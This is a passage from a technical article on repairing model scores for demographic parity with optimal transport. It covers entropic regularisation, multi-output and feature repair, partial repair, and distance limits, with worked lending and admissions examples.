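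T(x) = Σ_j y_j v_j exp(−(x − y_j)²/ε) / Σ_j v_j exp(−(x − y_j)²/ε),

where y_j are the target's points and v_j the column scaling factors from Sinkhorn's algorithm. The factor for x itself cancels, so there is no need to run the algorithm again.

### Debiasing the map

It is also possible to correct the map. Pooladian, Cuturi and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Debiaser Beware*, study a version that adds back the shrinkage that the projection would cause if the group's target were its own distribution. For normal distributions, the corrected slope is

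c/a² + 1 − c₀/a²,

where c₀ is the covariance of the regularised plan from the group to itself. In the running example, the standard deviations become 11.46 in A and 11.53 in B instead of 9.3 and 10.0, and about 4.1% of each group pass at 75.5.

Pooladian and colleagues warn against applying this correction everywhere. As ε grows, the uncorrected projection sends every score to the target's mean, while the corrected one only shifts each group's mean and leaves its spread unchanged. Shifting is closer to the exact map in the running example, but sending every score to the mean is closer if a group's standard deviation is more than twice the target's. They also proved that, for any ε below 1, the correction can increase the error by an arbitrarily large factor for some distributions. In their experiments, small samples could make the corrected map much worse.

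### Drawing the repaired score at random

The lender can draw one destination at random, using the probabilities the plan assigns, instead of averaging the destinations. Each group's new scores then follow the target exactly, because every plan has the target as its column sums. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with synthetic data, which followed the chosen target under every plan used in the experiment.

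Parity now holds at any ε, but people with equal raw scores get different repaired scores. With the exact barycenter as the target and ε = 100, a member of A with a raw score of 60 gets a repaired score drawn from a normal distribution with mean 55.5 and standard deviation 6.8. The repaired scores of two such people differ by 7.7 points on average. At a threshold of 60, each has a one-in-four chance of passing, although the exact repair would reject both.

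Random draws also reverse rankings. A member of A with a raw score of 60 ends up above one with 70 about 17% of the time. Such reversals can occur even if the target is the group's own distribution and no score needs to change. Across the whole population, the average squared change in score is about 98, compared with 52.5 for the exact repair.

Exact repair uses random draws only for people with tied scores, within the ranks they share. Regularised repair uses them for everyone, only because the lender chose a faster computation. For a single score, the gain in speed does not justify the added randomness. Where a random draw is unavoidable, the lender should at least store it, as with jitter.

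Demographic parity alone can't show that a regularised repair has worked. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* proves that as ε grows, the plan approaches the one that assigns new scores independently of raw ones. At that extreme, projection gives everyone a score of 55.5 and random assignment gives each person a random score unrelated to their raw one, yet both satisfy demographic parity perfectly.

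### Which repair software regularises

Several methods for repairing a single score do not regularise, including the EquiPy package and the methods by Chzhen and colleagues and by Xian and colleagues. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) does not regularise either, because it builds its maps from cumulative distribution and quantile functions.

The position is less clear for FAIM, a method that uses optimal transport to compromise between calibration and equal average scores among people with the same true outcome. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Beyond Incompatibility* and remark that using a transport plan requires some form of randomisation. The package description, PyPI's *FAIM*, gives neither a solver nor a regularisation strength, but the package requires scores between 0 and 1. On that scale, an ε of 0.01 would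 be as strong as an ε of 100 in the running example. Before relying on such a package, a user should search its source code for calls to a Sinkhorn or Bregman solver and note the regularisation strength and any scaling of the transport costs.

Users can check a package that aims at demographic parity by simulating a large sample from the two groups in the running example and repairing it with population weights. An exact repair gives both groups a standard deviation of about 11.5. A larger value shared by both groups suggests a widened target, while different values in the two groups suggest projection. If the same person's repaired score changes noticeably between runs, the package is sampling from a transport plan.

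### Choosing ε

Where regularisation is necessary, ε can be treated as noise with a standard deviation of √(ε/2) points, which is about 7 points at ε = 100 and one point at ε = 2.

| ε | After dividing costs by 10,000 | Widened target | A, projected onto exact target | B, projected onto exact target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 13.5 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
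| 1,000 | 0.1 | 25.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The last three columns give standard deviations, which should all be 11.5. At ε = 1,000 the projected scores are nearly useless, because only 3.7% of group A and 10.5% of group B pass a threshold of 60, compared with 35% of each group after exact repair.

For small ε, the widening of the target and the loss from projection each change the standard deviation by roughly ε/(4σ) points, where σ is the spread of the group. To keep each error below δ points, the lender can set ε to about 4σδ, using the narrowest group's σ. With σ = 10 and δ = 0.1, ε should be about 4, or 0.0004 after scaling. This rule comes from normal distributions, so it is only a starting point for other shapes.

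Sampling error limits how much accuracy is useful. The standard deviation of 1,000 normal scores with σ = 10 has a standard error of about 0.22 points, and the same rule then gives an ε of about 9. A much smaller ε slows the computation without noticeably improving the repair. Chizat also does not recommend a small regularisation strength by default, because the doubly regularised barycenter quickly becomes less stable as the strength falls.

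*Two-Sample Homogeneity Test via Entropic Optimal Transport* (2026) uses regularised transport to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. When the regularisation strength ε was very small, the test produced far too many false alarms, especially with several dimensions, and took much longer to compute. When ε was deliberately set too high, the test still detected differences between means but missed many other differences. This is expected, because the Sinkhorn divergence approaches the squared difference of the means as ε grows.

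A regularised distance can also mislead an audit of the repair, because with a large ε it could be almost zero for two groups with equal averages and very different tails. For a single score, the lender would do better to sort the repaired scores of people not used to fit the maps and compare the groups' acceptance rates at every threshold, including the high ones where few people pass.

A debiased target allows a larger ε, since its standard deviation is off by only 0.01 points at ε = 100 in the running example. But debiasing the target does not correct the projection, which still needs a small ε or its own correction. In either case, it is worth repeating the whole repair with ε halved. If this moves individual scores by more than the lender can tolerate, the original ε was too large.

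## Scores with several components, and repair of features

Many models return several numbers for each person, such as class probabilities, predictions of several outcomes, or an embedding, which is a long vector that summarises an image or text for use by other programs. Treating each component as a separate score and sorting it as before can leave large differences between the groups.

Suppose a college predicts applicants' marks in mathematics and writing. In two equally large groups, each mark follows N(50, 10²), but the correlation between the marks is 0.8 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 2. Repairing each mark separately changes nothing, because each already has the same distribution in both groups. Yet if the college requires predicted marks above 50 in both subjects, it admits 40% of group 1 and 10% of group 2.

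Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing*, give a similar example in which a college admits only members of one group. They therefore require the whole vector to have the same distribution in every group. Acceptance rates are then equal across groups under any rule that uses only the vector.

### What replaces ranks

For a single score, the optimal transport map matches values of equal rank. For a vector of scores, the optimal map is the Brenier map, which exists whenever the starting group's scores have a density. It is the gradient of a convex function, just as an increasing function of one variable is the slope of a convex curve. Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán had proved a similar result before Brenier, as del Barrio and colleagues point out.

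In the college example, the Brenier map to the barycenter sends a member of group 1 with marks (50 + a, 50 + b) to

(50 + (4a − 2b)/3, 50 + (4b − 2a)/3).

The map for group 2 has plus signs in place of the minus signs. After the repair, the two marks are independent in both groups, each with a standard deviation of 8.9. A quarter of each group scores above 50 in both subjects. The average squared change is 40.

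Under joint repair, each repaired mark depends on both raw marks, so the repair can reverse the order of two people in the same group on a single mark. In group 1, an applicant with 60 in mathematics and 50 in writing moves to 63.3 and 43.3. Another with 58 and 40 moves to 67.3 and 31.3, and overtakes the first in mathematics. Joint repair is useful when decisions combine the marks, but a college that uses each mark on its own would do better to repair them separately.

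Li and colleagues proved that the theorem about the closest fair score also holds for vectors. If each group's scores have a density and finite variance, the closest score with demographic parity moves each group's scores to the barycenter by that group's Brenier map, and the average squared change is U. The first half of the earlier proof, which follows Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, applies unchanged because it only compares the cost of a transport plan with the W2 distance. The second half used ranks to find the optimal map; for vectors, Brenier's theorem provides that map instead. If the raw vector contains the best possible predictions, the repaired vector is again the most accurate fair score in squared error.

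A finite sample has no density, so a repair has to use an optimal plan instead of a map. The plan covers only the people in the sample, and without ranks, another rule is needed to repair the scores of new people.

### Assigning one of several classes

Sometimes only the predicted class matters, not the probabilities behind it. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, require the share of people assigned to each class to be the same in every group. With k classes, a person's probabilities form a point s in a simplex, which is a triangle when k is 3. Each corner represents certainty about one class, so choosing a class means moving s to a corner.

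If s contains the true probabilities, assigning class i is wrong with probability 1 − s_i. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between s and corner i. The lowest possible error rate under parity is therefore

min_q Σ_s (w_s/2) W1(μ_s, q),

where q ranges over distributions on the corners and W1 uses the sum of absolute differences as its distance. The formula gives the whole error rate, including errors that would occur without the fairness requirement.

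Suppose a bank predicts whether customers will choose a basic, standard or premium account. Half of each group has probabilities of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for the three accounts. The other half has (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) in group A and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in group B. Without a fairness requirement, the bank's predictions are wrong for 40% of each group. If A makes up 70% of the population, the most accurate assignment with parity predicts standard for half of each group and premium for the other half. A's predictions don't change. In B, the people most likely to choose a basic account are now predicted to choose premium, which raises the group's error rate to 65% and the overall rate to 47.5%. The larger group's distribution alone determines the target, as can also happen with a W1 median.

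Given a sample, a linear program finds the common shares and the transport plans together. Xian and colleagues extend the plans to new people using the best map to the corners, which has a simple form when the score distributions are continuous. This map adds a fixed bonus to each class probability, with different bonuses for each group, and chooses the class with the largest total. For each group, a second linear program recovers the bonuses from that group's plan. If many people share the same probabilities, a little random noise breaks the ties.

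The resulting classes satisfy parity, apart from sampling error, even if the model's probabilities are poor. Poor probabilities only raise the error rate, by at most the average sum of absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the parity gap for new people is of the order √(k/(nw)), where k is the number of classes, n the sample size and w the smallest group's share. With five classes, 100,000 people and a smallest group of 1%, this is about 0.07.

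Xian and colleagues tested the method on four data sets. The largest contains 1.6 million US income records, which they used once with two groups and two income classes and once with five racial groups and five classes. They also predicted people's occupations from their biographies. The method reached smaller parity gaps than FairProjection, an earlier method for several groups and classes, and was generally more accurate at a given gap. Its advantage was clearest on the occupation task. Some gap remained on the tasks with many groups and classes, and they attribute this mainly to a shortage of data.

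### Repairing the whole vector

An organisation that uses the probabilities themselves, or passes an embedding to other programs, needs to repair the whole vector. Li and colleagues do this in five steps.

1. Compute an optimal plan between the samples of every pair of groups.
2. For each person, find the average destination in every group, counting the person's own position as the destination in their own group. Then average these destinations with the groups' shares as weights.
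3. Use the resulting points as an approximate barycenter.
4. Compute an optimal plan from each group to this target, and draw each sampled person's repaired vector from it.
5. For a new person, average the repaired vectors of sampled people in the same group, giving more weight to those with similar raw vectors.

The approximate barycenter's weighted sum of squared distances is at most twice the minimum. Computing it requires m(m − 1)/2 transport plans for m groups, so the work does not grow exponentially with the number of groups.

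Step 5 is a kernel regression. If x_i is a sampled person's raw vector and t_i the repaired one, a new person with raw vector x receives

Σ_i K((x − x_i)/h) t_i / Σ_i K((x − x_i)/h),

where K is a bell-shaped function and the bandwidth h sets how close two people must be to count as similar. A large h averages many destinations and pulls everyone towards the middle, much as barycentric projection does. A very small h copies the destination of the nearest sampled person.

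Li and colleagues state that a smaller h works better in theory and in practice, until numerical problems appear. However, only one of the two terms in their bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks as h falls. The other is proportional to 1/h⁴ times the squared W2 distance between the sample and the population, so for a fixed sample, a very small h makes the bound useless.

With more components, the squared distance can also shrink more slowly as the number of people, n, grows. For k components, with k above 4, a result that Li and colleagues cite allows a rate as slow as n^(−2/k). Halving the squared distance could then take 32 times as many people for ten components, and 2⁶⁴ times as many for 128. The theory therefore guarantees little for long vectors, though real embeddings often vary in far fewer directions than they have components, so the worst case may not apply.

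| Data | What the model returns | Groups | People used to fit the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, photographs of faces | ten attribute probabilities | gender and age, four groups | about 8,100 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | five disease probabilities | gender and age, four groups | about 11,200 |
| Customer, marketing records | a probability for each customer category | gender and marital status, four groups | 8,068 |
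| UTKFace, photographs of faces | an embedding with 512 components | race, five groups | about 19,000 |

On the faces and X-rays, the method left much less unfairness at the same accuracy than several alternatives, including one that repairs each probability separately. Accuracy hardly fell on the X-rays. On the customer data, the method balanced accuracy and parity better than the others, including Xian and colleagues' method, particularly when the parity requirement was strict. Li and colleagues also repaired the UTKFace embeddings and a set of 128-component CelebA embeddings. Joint repair brought the groups' joint distributions closer together, but repairing each component separately did not.

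None of these repairs used entropic regularisation. Li and colleagues instead fitted the CelebA and CheXpert repairs on 5% of the training images, because exact plans between large groups take too long to compute. With four groups of equal size, a plan between two groups has about four million entries for the CelebA sample and 1.7 billion for the full training set. Regularisation would allow a larger sample but would blur the plan.

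### Repairing the features

The same mathematics applies when the vector contains a model's inputs instead of its outputs. The total repair of del Barrio and colleagues moves each group's features to the barycenter.

With two samples of different sizes, an optimal plan has to split some people's weight among several destinations. Barycentric projection, which averages each person's destinations, would leave the groups with different distributions. Del Barrio and colleagues prefer to replace each person with weighted records, one for each destination. Both groups then consist of the same records with the same weights.

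They tested both versions on US census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. They trained the classifiers on unrepaired data from 27,325 people and then repaired the features of 2,500 others. The last column shows the rate at which the classifier predicted a high income for women, divided by the rate for men.

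| Classifier | Repair | Error rate | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | none | 20.6% | 0.50 |
| | each feature separately | 21.3% | 0.94 |
| | joint, averaged | 21.8% | 0.94 |
| | joint, split | 20.8% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | none | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| | each feature separately | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| | joint, averaged | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| | joint, split | 20.5% | 1.00 |

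The split repair barely reduced the logistic regression's accuracy, but it removed most of the random forest's advantage in accuracy. The plan came from the same 2,500 people as the test results, so the ratio of exactly 1 doesn't show what the ratio would be for new people. A split record also has no single prediction, so to give each person one answer and keep parity, a lender would have to draw one of the person's records at random.

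### A bound on the price, and a gap in it

Del Barrio and colleagues also bounded the accuracy that total repair can cost. Let K be the largest rate at which the probability of a good outcome changes as the features change. Their theorem compares the best classifier on the repaired features with the best one on the raw features and the group. According to the theorem, the difference in error rates is at most

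2√2 K √(Σ_s w_s W2(μ_s, ν)²),

where ν is the common target. The barycenter minimises this expression and reduces it to 2√2 K √U. (A formula printed after the theorem has a squared distance where the distance itself should stand, apparently a slip.)

The bound is loose. In the lending example, suppose the score is the only feature and the chance of repayment changes by at most one percentage point per point of score. With √U at 7.2 points, the bound allows the error rate to rise by 20 percentage points. A slightly sharper inequality in the proof would replace 2√2 with 2 and lower the allowed rise to 14 percentage points.

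A more serious problem is that the proof uses a classifier that still takes each person's group as an input, although the repaired data are supposed to hide it. Suppose the features have the same distribution in two equally large groups, but 90% of one group and 10% of the other repay their loans, whatever their features. The features need no repair, so the bound is zero. Yet hiding the group raises the best classifier's error rate from 10% to 50%. The bound holds if people with the same features have the same chance of a good outcome in both groups. Otherwise, hiding the group can add error that the bound leaves out.

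### Random repair

Total repair may reduce accuracy too much. An alternative is to move each score part of the way to the barycenter, but a classifier may still tell the groups apart. Suppose two equally large groups have scores spread evenly from 60 to 70 and from 40 to 50. If every score moves 40% of the way to the barycenter, the groups occupy 56 to 66 and 44 to 54, and anyone can still infer a person's group from their score.

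Del Barrio and colleagues therefore proposed random repair, which fully repairs each person's features with a chosen probability λ and otherwise leaves them unchanged. They measure the remaining difference between the groups with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups assign to any set of feature values. The lowest balanced error rate for guessing a person's group is half of one minus this distance. Random repair keeps the distance at or below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.4 in the example, the best guess has a balanced error rate of 20%, compared with zero when everyone moves 40% of the way.

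On the census data, the logistic regression with random repair needed λ = 0.3 to reach a ratio of 0.8 after allowing for sampling error, and its error rate was 20.7%. Moving everyone part of the way required 55% of the full movement and gave an error rate of 21.4%. For the random forest, both methods needed a level of 0.5, and the error rates were 19.3% with random repair and 20.8% with partial movement. Random repair was more accurate for both classifiers, but it treats people with identical features differently at random.

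### Records that arrive later

A lender can't recompute a plan for every new application. In *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) learn the repair from a small set of records that include the protected attribute and apply it to a large archive. For each feature, they estimate the groups' distributions on a grid and compute a plan from each group to the barycenter. They round a new value at random to one of the two nearest grid points, then draw its repaired value from the plan.

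The data are repaired separately for people with and without a college education, so the repair leaves differences that arise because one group has more graduates, and does not aim at overall demographic parity. A symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the two education levels, measures the remaining dependence on the protected attribute.

| Archive data | Before repair | After repair |
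|---|---|---|
| Simulated, first feature | 6.28 | 0.39 |
| Simulated, second feature | 6.38 | 0.44 |
| Census, age | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Census, weekly hours | 1.31 | 0.37 |

In the simulation, 500 records were enough to repair 5,000 others, and about 30 grid points per feature gave nearly the full benefit. The census repair used 10,000 records to repair about 35,000 and was less effective, particularly for age. Langbridge and colleagues suggest that the two parts of the census data may follow different distributions. They left for later work the question of how much the repair damages the data. Because the method repairs one feature at a time, it also misses differences in correlation, such as those between the two groups of college applicants.

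De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, extend a joint repair to new people. Each sampled person i has raw features x_i and repaired features t_i. The method finds numbers ψ_i for which x_i · t_i − ψ_i is larger than x_i · t_j − ψ_j for every other person j. A new person with features x is assigned the t_i for which x · t_i − ψ_i is largest. The assigned value jumps as x varies, so a second step smooths the rule while still sending each sampled x_i to t_i. The smoothed map is still the gradient of a convex function, as a Brenier map should be.

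The experiments hardly test this advantage. On 1,000 German credit records, De-Diego and colleagues compared people aged 25 or under with older people, but they repaired only the amount of credit, and looking up ranks is enough for a single feature. The ratio of the groups' predicted success rates improved clearly for at least one of three classifiers, and accuracy stayed about the same. A classifier could still infer a person's age from the other features. Their only test of joint repair used simulated people with three features. They fitted the repair on 400 people, applied it to 80 new ones and judged the result by eye.

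### Learning the repair with a neural network

A neural network can learn a repair that applies to new people from the start. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* introduces BaryFM, a network that learns the direction and speed at which each vector should move from its group to the barycenter. It moves a new person's vector in the same way. The network also takes the groups' weights as an input, so a developer can train it once and then compare weighting by population share with equal weighting.

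BaryFM uses entropic regularisation to find the target during training. It starts with weighted averages of randomly chosen members, one from each group, then repeatedly moves each point to the weighted average of its barycentric projections onto the groups. For normally distributed groups with equal variances, an exact version of this procedure converges to the same narrow target as the product reference. If each group has a standard deviation of 10 and ε = 100, the target's standard deviation would be 7.1.

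BaryFM had the best average rank among 15 competing methods on ten benchmarks of domain adaptation, the task of making a classifier work on data that differs from its training data. Good results on these benchmarks do not guarantee parity, which depends on how closely the flows map different groups to the same distribution. A developer choosing a solver for repair should therefore compare the groups' joint distributions on people whose data was not used to fit the solver, with the same classifier and weights for every solver.

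## Partial repair between the raw and the common distribution

Full repair may change scores more than an organisation is willing to accept. In the running example the average squared change is 52.5, so a typical score moves by about 7 points. Partial repair moves each score only a share θ of the way to its fully repaired value. If T_s is the full map for group s, the partial map is

T_s,θ(x) = (1 − θ) x + θ T_s(x).

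The repair level θ runs from 0, which leaves the raw scores unchanged, to 1, which repairs them fully. At θ = 0.5, a raw score of 60 in group B becomes 63.5, compared with 67 under full repair. A raw score of 70 in group A, which has the same rank within its group, becomes 68.5. The gap between the two scores falls from 10 points to 5.

### The cost of a repair level

Every score moves θ times as far as under full repair, so the average squared change is θ²U. After partial repair, group s has the score (1 − θ)Q_s(u) + θQ̄(u) at rank u. The weighted average of these scores over the groups is still Q̄(u), so the barycenter stays the same and each group's distance from it shrinks to 1 − θ times its original value. Unfairness is the average of the squared distances, so (1 − θ)²U remains.

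| θ | Average squared change | Remaining unfairness | A accepted at 60 | B accepted at 60 | B's rate / A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 52.5 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 29.5 | 45.7% | 19.0% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 41.7% | 23.1% | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 29.5 | 3.3 | 38.1% | 28.2% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 0 | 34.8% | 34.8% | 1.00 |

The ratio in the last column reaches 0.8, the minimum under the four-fifths rule, when θ is about 0.81. At that θ, the average squared change is about 35, two-thirds of its value under full repair. At a threshold of 45, a θ of 0.62 is enough to reach 0.8. A lender who wants to satisfy the rule therefore has to consider its likely thresholds when choosing θ.

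### Why no other compromise does better

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, proved that if the raw scores f have no ties, partial repair changes them as little as possible for the unfairness that remains. Any score g with unfairness of at most (1 − θ)²U has a mean squared difference from f of at least θ²U, and partial repair attains this minimum. When f is the best possible prediction, partial repair also increases the mean squared prediction error by θ²U.

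The proof uses the triangle inequality. Here, the distance between two sets of group distributions is the square root of the weighted average of the groups' squared W2 distances. Let ν be the barycenter of the distributions that g produces.

1. The raw distributions are at least √U away from ν, because no common distribution is closer to them than their own barycenter.
2. Going from the raw distributions to ν by way of g's distributions can't be shorter than going directly. The first leg is at most √E(f − g)², as in the proof for full repair. The second leg is at most (1 − θ)√U, by the condition on g.
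3. Therefore √E(f − g)² is at least θ√U, and squaring gives θ²U, which is what partial repair costs.

As Li and colleagues note, the same formula holds for scores with several components.

Chzhen and Schreuder point out that halving the unfairness takes less than 9% of the average squared change that full repair requires. It needs a θ of only 0.29, which gives an average squared change of 4.5 in the running example. The percentage makes partial repair look better than it is, because unfairness and change are both measured as squares. In points, the typical change θ√U and the typical remaining distance (1 − θ)√U always add up to √U, so reducing the distance by one point requires one more point of change. At θ = 0.29, B's acceptance rate at a threshold of 60 is still only 0.44 times A's.

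Unfairness, U, also gives little direct information about acceptance rates. Chzhen and Schreuder bound the largest gaps in acceptance rates by the fourth root of the remaining U, times a factor that depends on the groups' sizes and densities. If that factor stays the same, halving the bound takes a sixteenfold reduction in U, which means θ = 0.75. They still prefer U to the acceptance gaps, partly because it has the same units as prediction error and partly because it grows when a model stretches all its scores. But a lender who would stretch the threshold too may not consider the stretched scores more unfair.

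Rather than fix θ, a developer may prefer to penalise unfairness by minimising E(f − g)² + λU(g), where λ is the weight of the penalty. This reduces to minimising θ² + λ(1 − θ)², which gives θ = λ/(1 + λ). Equal weights (λ = 1) give θ = 0.5, and the θ of 0.81 needed for the four-fifths rule corresponds to a λ of about 4.4.

When the maps are fitted on a sample, the remaining unfairness may exceed its target by chance. Chzhen and Schreuder derive a safety margin for linear regression with normally distributed features, where the groups differ only by a constant shift. The developer multiplies 1 − θ by 1 − e/√Û, where Û is the estimated unfairness and e is a bound on the estimation error. If √Û is 7.2 points and e is 0.7, a developer aiming for θ = 0.5 should use about 0.55. If e is larger than √Û, the developer can't tell from the sample how unfair the model is and should use full repair.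 Chzhen and Schreuder prove that, in this setting, no method with the same guarantee can reduce the error by more than a constant factor.

### The continuous fairness algorithm

Zehlike and colleagues had already proposed partial repair in their continuous fairness algorithm, as a way to balance four requirements:

- individual fairness: people with similar raw scores get similar repaired scores;
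- group fairness: nobody can infer a person's group from the repaired score;
- monotonicity: a person with a higher raw score never gets a lower repaired score;
- utility: the repaired scores stay as close as possible to the raw ones.

If the groups' raw scores differ, typically the only way to meet the first three requirements is to give everyone the same score, which is useless to the decision maker. Zehlike and colleagues therefore require individual fairness and monotonicity only between members of the same group.

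They interpret θ as a position between two "worldviews", a term from Friedler and colleagues. Both are assumptions about people's true abilities, which nobody can observe. Under "what you see is what you get", the raw scores reflect those abilities accurately, so θ should be 0. Under "we're all equal", the groups have the same true abilities and every difference between their scores comes from bias or other distortions, so θ should be 1. An intermediate θ suits someone who attributes part of the difference to distortion, though the scores alone can't show how large that part is.

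Zehlike and colleagues suggest a higher θ where the data are probably biased, and where a decision shapes someone's future, as in college admission. They suggest a lower θ for decisions that mainly reward past performance. They think a broad democratic debate should ideally determine the choice.

Their theorem covers only θ = 1, where it shows that the barycenter maximises utility and disturbs the gaps within groups least. Chzhen and Schreuder's result extends the utility claim to intermediate values of θ, provided that all groups have the same θ.

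Zehlike and colleagues also allow a different θ for each group, for example a higher one for people who face bias on several grounds at once. Using different values can require larger score changes to reach the same level of unfairness. If the lender in the running example repairs B's scores fully and leaves A's alone, the average squared change is 36.8 and the remaining unfairness is 4.7. A common θ of 0.7 would leave the same unfairness with an average squared change of 25.7. Repairing only B's scores means that nobody in A loses any points, but it raises the population's average score by about three.

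### Two experiments and a warning sign

Zehlike and colleagues tested the algorithm on rankings and measured the loss in ranking quality with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). NDCG adds up the scores of the top k people, giving less weight to lower places, and divides the total by the total for an ideal ranking. They used the raw ranking as the ideal, so NDCG here measures how far a repair departs from the raw scores and doesn't measure any loss of accuracy in predicting real outcomes.

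The first data set was synthetic, with 100,000 people in six equally large groups, three of them disadvantaged. At worst, NDCG fell by 3.9% at θ = 0.5 and by 10.1% at θ = 1. The fairness measure was each group's share of the top k divided by its share of the population. The table shows the smallest k at which this ratio reaches 0.8.

| Disadvantaged group | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
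| Least disadvantaged | 53,000 | 46,000 | 5,000 |
| Middle | 64,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 |
| Most disadvantaged | 95,000 | 93,000 | 91,000 |

Half repair made little difference to any of the three groups, while full repair helped the least disadvantaged one greatly. However, the software's output at θ = 1, shown in the last column, was far from demographic parity. After exact full repair, each group would make up about a sixth of the top k at every k, and the ratio would be close to 1 from near the top. Instead, the most disadvantaged group's ratio was still below 0.8 at rank 90,000, so that group must have filled more than 46% of the last 10,000 places.

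The second data set contained the scores of 21,792 law students on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which served as raw scores. Zehlike and colleagues compared only θ = 0 and θ = 1 and focused on black students, who made up less than 6% of the total. Full repair reduced NDCG by at most 1.2%. In a class of 500, it raised the ratio for black students from less than 0.2 to about 1, although the ratio fell below 0.8 again at some lower ranks. The loss in NDCG was small partly because about 84% of the students were white, so the barycenter lies close to their distribution and most scores hardly have to move.

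The results at θ = 0 are a warning sign, because the algorithm should then return the raw scores and leave the top k people unchanged. On the synthetic data, only 75.1% of them were the same at around rank 2,000, so about 500 of the top 2,000 had changed. On the law school data, the overlap fell to 71.7% at rank 600.

Zehlike and colleagues explain that the algorithm works less well for groups that are small or vary little within some range of scores. They advise using the raw scores instead of setting θ to 0, and they consider the method unsuitable when only the first 10 to 100 people are accepted.

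This explanation is incomplete. The full map has no influence on the partial repair formula when θ = 0, so even a badly estimated map would leave every score unchanged. The software must have either done something other than apply the formula or ordered tied people differently. Ties are plausible because the synthetic scores are whole numbers between 3 and 88, and hundreds of people could share the score at the cut-off. NDCG also stayed very close to 1 at θ = 0, so the people who swapped places probably had almost equal scores.

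Running a repair at θ = 0 is therefore an easy way to test any package. If the ranking changes, some of the changes at higher values of θ also have a cause other than the repair.

### Limits on the gap between groups

Chzhen and Schreuder require the remaining unfairness to be at most a given share of the original. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* instead sets an absolute limit of τ points on the Wasserstein distance between any two groups, so groups that are already close enough keep their raw scores. The user also chooses whether to measure this distance with W1 or W2, which average the gaps between two groups' scores at equal ranks, or with W∞, which is the largest such gap.

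For two groups and squared error, each choice has an explicit solution. Let D(u) = Q_A(u) − Q_B(u) be the raw gap at rank u and D′(u) the gap after repair. The limit restricts only the gap, so the best repair keeps the weighted average Q̄(u) as it was. The new scores at rank u are

Q̄(u) + w_B D′(u) in A and Q̄(u) − w_A D′(u) in B,

and the average squared change is w_A w_B ∫₀¹ (D(u) − D′(u))² du. What remains is to find the D′ closest to D that respects the limit.

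- Under a W1 limit, the best repair subtracts the same number of points from every gap and closes any gap smaller than that. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding.
- Under a W2 limit, it shrinks all gaps by the same factor. This is partial repair with θ = 1 − τ/W2(μ_A, μ_B).
- Under a W∞ limit, it cuts every gap larger than τ down to τ and leaves the others alone, which is known as clipping.

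In the running example, the raw gap is 15 − 5z(u), so it is largest among low scorers. The table shows the gaps in points for τ = 7.5.

| Rank within the group | Raw gap | W1 limit | W2 limit | W∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.4 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 8.6 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| 98% | 4.7 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The three limits distribute the change differently. With the W1 limit, almost everyone in A loses 2.3 points and almost everyone in B gains 5.4, and only those near the top move less. With the W2 limit, people move in proportion to the gap at their rank. Clipping concentrates the change on low scorers. At the 10% rank, a member of B gains nearly 10 points and a member of A loses about 4, while the top 7% of each group keep their raw scores.

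The choice also decides which thresholds become fairer. The last three columns below give B's acceptance rate divided by A's.

| Limit of 7.5 points on | Average squared change | Threshold 45 | Threshold 60 | Threshold 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (raw scores) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| W1 | 11.9 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| W2 | 14.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| W∞ | 16.9 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

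The W∞ limit is the strictest of the three and changes the scores most, but at a threshold of 75 it does not narrow the gap in acceptance rates. A lender who accepts only high scorers would do better with the W1 limit, which changes the scores less and gives both groups the same acceptance rate at every threshold from about 72 to the top of the scale. These results depend on where the two groups' scores differ. If they differed most among high scorers, the W∞ limit would help most at high thresholds.

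With more than two groups, the W∞ problem is still easy to solve. At each rank, the best repair moves every group's score to the nearest point in some interval of width τ. Suppose three equally large groups score 60, 58 and 40 at some rank, and τ is 10. The best interval runs from 46 to 56, so the scores become 56, 56 and 46. Choosing each rank's interval separately may put a group's scores out of order, but sorting them corrects this without widening any gap. A W1 or W2 limit applies to all ranks together, and the solution generally requires an iterative algorithm.

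### Penalties on the remaining difference

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, add a penalty to the squared error instead of setting a limit. They treat two groups and compare two penalties. The first is λ times the squared W2 distance between the groups' repaired scores. When the model knows each person's group, the solution is again partial repair, with

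θ = λ/(λ + w_A w_B).

In the running example, w_A w_B is 0.21, so λ = 0.21 gives θ = 0.5. If B made up 3% of the population, the same λ would give θ = 0.88. A fixed penalty leads to more repair when one group is small, because moving a small group adds little to the average error.

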